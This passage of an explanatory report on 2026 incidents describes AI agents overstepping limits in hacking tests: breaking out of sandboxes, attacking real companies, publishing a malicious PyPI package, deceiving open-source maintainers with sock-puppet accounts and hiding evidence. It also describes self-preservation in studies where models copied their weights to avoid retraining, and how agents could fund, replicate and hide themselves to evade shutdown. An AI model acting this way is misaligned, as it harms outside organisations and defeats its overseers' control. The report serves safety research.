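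The evidence is much better for the days up to 13 July than for the days after. The outside investigators did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI, so the company is the only source on it. Platformer quotes Patel's warning that the public evidence does not rule out hidden copies of the agents inside OpenAI, or even stolen weights. He doubts that either happened, and nothing published suggests that either did, but only OpenAI can check.

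### How good is the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. The researchers couldn't experiment on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The company could remove anything not already public, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word.

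The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they handled the drafting and OpenAI's edits, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that the company controlled the findings.

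The first transcripts they received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Cotra told Patel that they pieced together most of the story on the third visit, when they had a far fuller set. To test how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and traced all but one to an agent in the set. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, they would have traced that many less than 4% of the time, so the set probably included nearly every agent that wrote on the main board.

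Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read them. It made mistakes, invented some findings and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. Their main results don't depend only on its honesty, because they also read many messages themselves, and OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records support the outline of the attack. Their claims about the agents' motives and how rarely the agents deceived humans are less certain.

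### Cotra's assessment

Cotra gave a more personal judgement on her Substack, where she wrote that the incident was "far more severe than I expected", both in what motivated the agents and in what they achieved (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). She also wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra judged that the incident had covered 50% of the distance from the cases of reward hacking known six months earlier to a takeover. She was not giving a probability. The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. If agents became more ambitious, cooperative and deceptive by the same amount again, they might try to keep a hidden group of agents running there. She expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models, influence how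 the company trained them and weaken its security.

The events of 19 July support the first part of Cotra's argument. Agents gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's machines, using tools that other agents had left for them. Cotra acknowledges that these agents were conspicuous and that OpenAI soon stopped them, but she asks what less conspicuous agents might have done. Her question seems reasonable, because the stolen key went unnoticed for six days.

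Cotra's argument is weaker on what the agents would want. In July they went to extraordinary lengths for a test score, and many were willing to end their own runs for it. To maintain a lasting hidden presence, they would have to pursue something well beyond their assigned task. Some had begun to do this by collecting access because it might be useful to the group. Cotra's estimate of "more than 50%" depends heavily on a guess about whether collecting access would become a goal in itself for future models.

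## What happened in the other test incidents of 2026?

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company.

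All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag, as in OpenAI's test. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests for AI developers, had supplied them. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, though the models still had their usual safety training.

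The models got into the real systems through weak passwords and other well-known security flaws. None had to break out of anything, as OpenAI's agents had done, and none tried to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July but reached only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### What the models did when the targets looked real

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against its intended target. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. In its chain of thought, it described the website as real and its 433 users as "real app users". It still went on to download the users' email addresses, read chat histories and delete an account.

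Claude Mythos 5 had read that an employee of the fictional company would install a software package that did not yet exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. It eventually managed without a phone number and published the package.

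PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When the scanners began installing its package, it mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

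The third model was newer and had not been released. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model went looking for it and reached the public internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring machines were targets set up for other contestants, and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

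In July, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later restarted the newest model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

The model's good behaviour in the original run was partly luck. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about a 52% chance of stopping within 130 (1 − 0.945^13). But Anthropic notes that a model's decisions may be correlated, in which case it could have continued indefinitely.

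### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

Anthropic first viewed the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A model that has been told it is offline has some reason to think that anything it reaches is part of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still described a failure of operational security but also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

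In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew part of its July account, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements to describe what they believed. For the new assessment, it mainly examined what the models had done and the reasons they gave in their chains of thought. It also asked them follow-up questions and ran replays. In a replay, Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what the model had just read, and counted how often the model repeated its action. Anthropic has more confidence in the chains of thought and the answers than in the replays, because small details of the set-up can change a replay's result.

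Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1%. So the model could recognise the signs of a real system when it was not in the middle of an attack.

Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Adding such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. But it took the forbidden next step about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22%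 of those replays.

A reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity creates a kind of momentum that outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow.

These results are strong evidence against the excuse that the test had simply deceived Mythos 5, but they do not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and when the company tried to read the model's internal state, it found only weak hints of hidden doubt.

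Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. In follow-up questions it usually said that it had permission, and it guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the real site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. A similar sentence in the original prompt might have prevented this incident.

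In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It recognised that it could no longer do the task and tried to quit, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the harness incorrectly. The model tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it found the open connection, broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

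This is the best case for blaming the test, since a working exit might have ended the run before any harm. Similarly, when Anthropic edited the newest model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. But being unable to leave did not force either model to attack a stranger's computer. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

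Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now calls its decision to remove one type of training exercise a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model. The first included exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned its reward by accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without these exercises because it suspected that they made models lazy and its staff found that version much more usable.

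Anthropic's two explanations are therefore compatible. The models reached real companies because the tests were misconfigured. They were active there for 10 to 34 hours at a time, and faults in the models explain much of what they did.

### Who has checked Anthropic's account?

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check the most worrying case. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

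That investigation is separate from METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. In the risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misalignment, citing the test incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low".

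### The UK institute's case

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. It wanted to know what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so it also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. Willison was surprised that it had not restricted the agents' network access at all.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

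Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to Willison's account of the technical report, the agent found a public software project and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used a second account to pose as another person and vouch for the change. It also wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names.

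A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and posted a supporting comment from its second account. In its reasoning, it planned to delay that comment by a few minutes so that it would look like independent feedback. It publicly thanked the second account for its "independent verification". A human maintainer rejected the change.

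AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. It noticed the agent on 28 July because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, three days after the behaviour began.

AISI attributes the behaviour first to persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people, which nobody had told it to do. Some prompts also contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. These errors cannot fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed.

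The remaining factors were AISI's own choices. It left the agents' internet access open without monitoring designed to watch them in real time, because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revise that judgement soon enough. It also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

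The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this kind of thing "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The comparison fits an agent that pursues its assigned goal in a way its owner would have forbidden. It fits the attempted cover-up less well, because by then the agent was responding to a person who had publicly told it that its code was malware.

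AISI cannot yet say when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the episode was fictional. The cover-up would be much less alarming if the agent took the maintainer for a character in the test, but it would still show that the model can plan one.

The British case also limits how reassuring Anthropic's September assessment can be. Anthropic writes that in its four incidents, Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions or to coordinate with other agents. But in AISI's test in late July, Mythos 5 tried to hide its actions and left a false message for the next agent. AISI also reports that one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the challenge, and that later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left. Anthropic's assessment does not cover the AISI transcripts, which the company plans to examine separately.

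### Meta, Google, Moonshot and another OpenAI case

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by a testing partner had given the model unintended internet access. The partner was again Irregular. According to IBM, Irregular said the model had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

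The news came a day after Meta launched its first coding agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Meta told the BBC that it was investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

In early August, OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular that should have been offline. The website's name happened to match that of the fictional target. This sounds so much like the Opus 4.7 incident that it may have been the same exercise.

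Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Willison quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found publicly available login details. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google knew about the cases in July but did not disclose them until the newspaper asked in September. Google argued that they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped.

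The cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google therefore all involve the same testing firm, Irregular. They should not count as four independent signs that agents go looking for the internet, since Irregular's tests gave all of them the opportunity to reach it. But models from four developers with separate training programmes all used that opportunity to enter real systems, so the behaviour is not specific to one company's training.

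The evidence about Moonshot is weaker. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) says that Frontier Security, an American startup, reported that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment developed by AISI. The model reached the public internet and GitHub. But *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the environment's configuration was at fault. Until that is settled, the case is poor evidence that the model broke out.

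### The hacking tests compared

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited above do not settle the point.

| Case | Internet access intended? | Limits stated? | Safeguards off? | Barrier broken? | Did the model notice? | Who detected it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | No | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, many agents did and most continued | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | No | No | Yes | No | Raised the possibility briefly | Anthropic, seven months later |
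| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, and continued | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No | No | Yes | No | Considered it, then decided it was in a simulation | Anthropic; PyPI had removed the package |
| Anthropic, research model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, late, and stopped | Anthropic |
| AISI, mostly Mythos 5 | Yes | Not fully | Yes | No | Unclear | AISI |
| OpenAI, test at Irregular | No | — | — | No | No, took the site for part of the test | — |
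| Meta, Muse Spark | No | — | Reduced | No | — | — |
| Google, Gemini (three companies) | — | — | — | — | Yes, and stopped | — |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Disputed | — | — | Disputed | — | Frontier Security |

The Hugging Face attack is the only case in which agents undoubtedly broke through a barrier meant to keep them offline. In most of the others, someone had left a route to the internet open. Those cases are weaker evidence that sandboxes fail, but they are still evidence of how a model behaves when nothing stops it.

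### What do the rates say about ordinary use?

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 come to about one in twelve. Anthropic has since built a simulated hacking test that can't be solved honestly, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. None of these figures shows how often Mythos 5, or any other model, misbehaves in general.

Anthropic's low figure is based on every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, including runs where it had no reason to look beyond its target. The chance that a model attacks outsiders when it is stuck and has an open connection could be far higher. The 82% is probably too high, because the program running the simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

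AISI's figure is the most useful for comparing models, since all seven faced similar tests with open internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that takes unsanctioned action in 10% of runs would still have a 39% chance of taking none in nine runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind.

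Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because people who use these models at work rarely ask them to attack anything and normally have the safeguards switched on. It found that the hacking classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions would have stopped two of them. Hacking tests are also unusually likely to reveal rare misbehaviour because they reward persistence and are run many thousands of times.

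The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. In simulated programming and data jobs that no model could finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. Newer models tried less often, Claude Opus 5 in 15% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. In September, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis during what Willison describes as a web research task. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then found edits by OpenAI's agents on its own sites and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

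Ordinary use also involves far more runs than any test. If an agent did serious harm in one session out of a million, a service with ten million sessions a day would still have about ten cases daily. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.

AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is only partly reassuring, because the two organisations Anthropic reached in July did not know Claude had been in their systems until Anthropic told them.

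## Could an agent keep running without its owner?

None of the agents in the 2026 test incidents had to support itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI supplied the model, the computers and the electricity, and the agents stopped when their runs ended. An agent without an owner would have to obtain and pay for all three itself, and replace any that somebody took away. Sceptics object that computing costs too much, that someone can always shut the agent down, and that the models are too large to move, though this last objection has weakened most.

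### Getting hold of a model

Size is a serious obstacle for an agent trying to copy a leading company's model to other machines. Companies don't publish the size of their largest models, but suppose the weights of one take up 5 terabytes. Copying them over a connection that carries one gigabit per second would take about 11 hours, which gives the company time to notice. The copy would then need hardware to run on. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take eight machines with eight chips each. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, 64 of them would cost about $3,800 to $6,100 a day.

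Open-weight models are much easier to move. One that Air and colleagues tested, a 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s. The same connection could copy it in 16 minutes. Some of the agents in their tests worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that they could download the same files from Hugging Face, where they are public, instead of copying them.

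An agent could therefore switch from its original model to an open-weight one, such as Qwen. Its notes, accounts and instructions would carry over, since they are ordinary files, but its abilities would not. If a leading closed model set up such a successor, the successor would be less capable and, because it was trained differently, might not even continue the plan.

An agent's cheapest option is to pay a company for access to a model. It then needs only a small computer to run its harness, and some services that sell model access accept cryptocurrency. But each company can cut the agent off, which Hu and colleagues call a kill switch. The agent would therefore do better to keep accounts with several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

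### Covering the costs

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight, and it gets and spends the money it needs to keep running without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself, so that no single person can easily shut it down, and it can adapt its methods when conditions change. An agent can have only some of these properties, and the paper sorts the combinations into four levels.

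| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money, accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its computer or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Persistent | Rent new computers and start copies there | People remove copies faster than new ones start |
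| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its strategy, tools and code | The same, but the agent may adapt to countermeasures |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still at level 1 on this scale, because OpenAI was paying for everything they used. Skill at hacking raises an agent's level only if the agent uses it to get resources of its own.

To reach level 2, an agent has to break even. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

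E[*R*] ≥ *C*_inf + *C*_tool + *C*_cloud + *C*_tx + *C*_retry,

where E[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

Suppose an agent uses an open-weight model small enough to run on a single A100, an older AI chip that Air and colleagues say rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, the chip costs $36 a day. If other expenses come to $4 a day, the agent must earn $40 a day. Say it charges $10 for each small job, and customers accept and pay for 40% of its work. It earns an average of $4 per attempt, so it must attempt ten jobs a day to break even. All these figures except the rental price are illustrative.

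An agent that only breaks even on average will still go bankrupt eventually, just as a gambler with limited money in a fair game will eventually hit a losing streak long enough to ruin him. So the agent needs to earn more than it spends, as well as keep a reserve. With $400 saved, the agent in the example could survive ten days without income, but with the $7.61 that Fortune Cat had left, it would run out of money before the next morning.

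One agent could plausibly earn enough to pay the rent. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose author reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would pay for an A100 at $1 an hour ($168 a week), but not at $2. But one social media post is weak evidence, and Automaton's thousands of agents have not produced stronger evidence. Qu and colleagues also cite tests in which agents' work was worth more than it cost to produce. In those tests, however, the agents received one isolated task at a time and didn't have to find or keep customers.

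A real market would be harder. Websites try to detect and ban automated accounts, and many ask for proof of identity. Strangers can use prompt injection to trick an agent into sending them its money. A profitable line of work may also disappear as soon as other agents find it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge all these obstacles, so their claim that self-sovereign agents are "a near-term possibility" is more modest than it first sounds.

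Another objection is that the model in the example is cheap because it is small, and small models are worse at the work people pay for. A model good enough to cover its own costs may be far more expensive to run. This objection gets weaker every few months because each generation of small models can do more for the same rental cost. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M2.5 model already costs about a dollar an hour to run.

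An agent might make more money from crime than from blogging. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that adjusts its methods to whatever brings in money could drift into spam or fraud, even if its creator meant it to do honest work. They think safety training would make this less likely but could not rule it out. An agent could also avoid renting computers by running on stolen ones.

Who keeps the profits affects how independent the first such agents will be. The paper describes creators who share a wallet with their agents or collect a sort of tax from them, and it predicts that these arrangements will come before agents that keep everything they earn. That seems right, because most people who build something that makes money want a share of it. A creator who shares the wallet can empty it, and one who collects a tax has a reason to stay in touch with the agent and receives payments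 that investigators can trace.

### Pulling the plug

Anyone with access to the machine can stop an agent that runs in one place. To get past this, an agent has to treat every computer as disposable and start copies elsewhere. Qu and colleagues say that such a group of copies can persist when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

meaning that new copies start faster than people remove existing ones.

Suppose there are 100 copies of an agent, and each starts a new one about every ten days, a rate of 0.10 a day. If people remove copies at a rate of μ per copy per day, the expected number after *t* days is 100 × e^((0.10 − μ)*t*). After 30 days, there are about 55 copies if μ is 0.12 and about 182 if it is 0.08. In this example, a small change in how quickly hosting companies respond determines whether the population shrinks or grows.

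The two conditions are connected, because a copy that rents its computer costs money to start. If a new copy needs a week's expenses to get going, the agent in the earlier example has to save $280 for each one. To start 0.10 copies a day, it must save $28 a day, so it has to earn $68 a day rather than $40. It and each of its copies would then need to attempt 17 jobs a day, and a hundred copies would be competing for 1,700 jobs a day.

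Even a population that grows on average can die out by chance while it is small. In the version of this model that allows for chance, the line of a single copy with a start rate of 0.10 and a removal rate of 0.08 has an 80% chance (0.08/0.10) of eventually dying out. For ten copies the chance is about 11%, and for a hundred it is practically zero. Someone who catches an agent when it has only one or two copies is therefore far more likely to eliminate it.

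The model assumes that the rates stay the same and that people find each copy separately. In practice, the first copy investigators examine will probably help them find the rest. If the removal rate rose from 0.08 to 0.12 after the first month, the 182 copies would fall back to about 100 a month later. Copies may also depend on the same wallet, hosting company or model provider, so one decision could stop them all. But a level 4 agent might change its methods and lower the removal rate again. Nobody has measured either rate for a real population of agents, except perhaps Spore.fun's, which shrank until only its founder was left.

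Some technology is meant to make agents harder to shut down. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes agents with passwords sealed inside a processor and money on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. It argues that nobody involved could stop such an agent. The paper's precedent is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on a blockchain in 2016. The blockchain's users had to change the rules of the entire network to halt it, and not all of them agreed.

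Sealed hardware gives an agent only limited protection, because the computer's owner can still switch it off. A language model also needs powerful chips in a particular building, whereas thousands of computers can each keep a copy of a small blockchain program. The large number of such buildings protects an agent better. Hu and colleagues describe networks that pay volunteers in cryptocurrency for the use of their AI chips, and these volunteers have little reason to ask what their customers are running.

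Qu and colleagues answer the objection about central control by saying that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them from existing. They add that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. No government controls every computer, but making agents rarer could still eliminate those that survive by copying themselves. If few companies will host such an agent, it starts fewer copies, and below a certain rate of copying the whole population disappears.

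### Can models copy themselves?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first widely noticed claim that an agent could keep running without its owner. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves. It warned that AI systems might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against humans.

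In a follow-up from the same university, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models ten times each. They told each agent to copy itself to a second computing environment and gave it the login details. The agent had to transfer its weights and harness, install missing software and start a copy that answered messages. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One of the successful models had only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer.

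Both environments were on the same physical server, and the agent had permission to use the second one. Air and colleagues object that the Fudan agents did not have to break into anything and that no copy went on to make another. The task was closer to a systems administrator's routine work than to an escape. Pan and colleagues did show that the task requires planning and that models with better results on general tests also tend to do better at it. They also reported cases in which an agent discovered that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Those cases are some evidence about motives, but the researchers had set up the situation to see whether an agent would do this.

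OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on parts of the same problem and considered the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' harnesses had held the models back, and complained that the companies had not published enough detail for anyone to check. The companies were probably right about the risk at the time, even if their tests understated what the models could do, because copying files to a computer with a known password is only a small part of what an escaped agent would have to do.

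AISI built *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, to cover the rest. It divides replication into getting the weights, obtaining money and computers, installing a copy, and keeping it running out of human reach. Its 20 families of tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider and getting weights past security measures. The institute ran them in a sandbox, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

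The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, where the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of single attempts would reach 50% on that measure (1 − 0.933^10). A real agent might get ten attempts at opening an account, but probably not at stealing weights from a company that is watching for theft.

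No model passed the identity checks, which required a fake identity card and a matching selfie. Some tried to draw the card from simple shapes. AISI expected better image generators to improve these results considerably. The models also had trouble setting up copies that would last. Their scores may have been slightly too low, because some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical.

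AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by summer 2025, two models had passed 60% on 11 of the 20 families, compared with less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. They were still better at getting money and computers than at installing copies and keeping them running. An agent has to get through all the stages, so a 60% chance at each of four stages would give it only a 13% chance overall. At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. These scores are out of date, since the models tested are more than a year old.

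### Break in, copy, repeat

Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, tested the stages together in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a server, install a working model and harness on it, and check that the copy responded. The researchers built one simple security flaw into each server and excluded runs in which the agent refused the task.

The large Qwen model succeeded in 9 of 47 such runs, or 19%. A newer version with only 27 billion parameters, which runs on a single A100, succeeded in 16 of 48, or 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 29 of 36, or 81%. Claude Opus 4, released only nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. The researchers did not test the stronger models involved in the summer's incidents, such as Mythos 5.

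Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. The Claude and GPT results show how well an agent as capable as Claude could spread an open-weight model, and suggest what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India, each time through a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

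A single completed chain proves that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At 9%, a copy would have to attack about eleven such servers to produce one successor, and the population grows only if copies average more than one successor each.

Real servers would be harder to break into or use in other ways. The test servers had no defences beyond the flawed program, and the agents knew where to find them. They also held the passwords the agents needed and had the right chips, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would be finding suitable servers that an agent can break into. This is a convincing reason why no such population has spread yet, but the obstacle depends on how much hardware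 a useful model needs, and that amount keeps falling.

Once established, copies on stolen machines might last a while. Air and colleagues cite a security firm's finding that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder. If half the copies survived for ten days and the daily risk were constant, about 7% of the remaining copies would be removed each day. To keep the population steady, each copy would need to make a new one only about every two weeks, and making one took 30 to 60 minutes. This estimate is probably too favourable to the agent, because a company has more reason than most to notice when someone else starts using its expensive AI chips.

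Refusals offered some protection but were not reliable. The large Qwen model refused the task in 77 of its first 124 runs, whereas another Qwen model refused in none of its 31. How the researchers described the task also made a difference.

As the results improved, the companies gave replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues report that by 2026 Anthropic had dropped this requirement, and OpenAI had moved autonomous replication to a category that does not delay a release.

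### Would an agent try?

All the successful agents in the Palisade experiment were following instructions. The results are therefore directly relevant to the risk that someone will deliberately release a self-copying agent, but less relevant to the fear that a model will decide to leave on its own.

Models have sometimes tried to copy themselves in tests designed to tempt them to do so. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

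AISI, however, had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. METR reached a similar conclusion in spring 2026 (*Progress Report*, 2026). Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations. That seems sensible, because a model that runs away when researchers give it a reason and an opportunity may never have both in ordinary work.

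The July incident fits this pattern, since the agents collected a great deal of access to pass a test and made no known attempt to keep running after it ended. An agent with a much longer task, such as managing a business for a year, would have more reason to survive, like Omohundro's chess robot.

### Staying hidden inside a company

An agent inside an AI company wouldn't need to earn money or move any weights, because the best models and thousands of suitable chips are already there. It would only have to use them without anyone noticing. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 dealt instead with agents inside companies.

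METR asked whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could do software work that takes experts days or weeks, but they were noticeably worse at stealth, strategy and predicting what an opponent would do.

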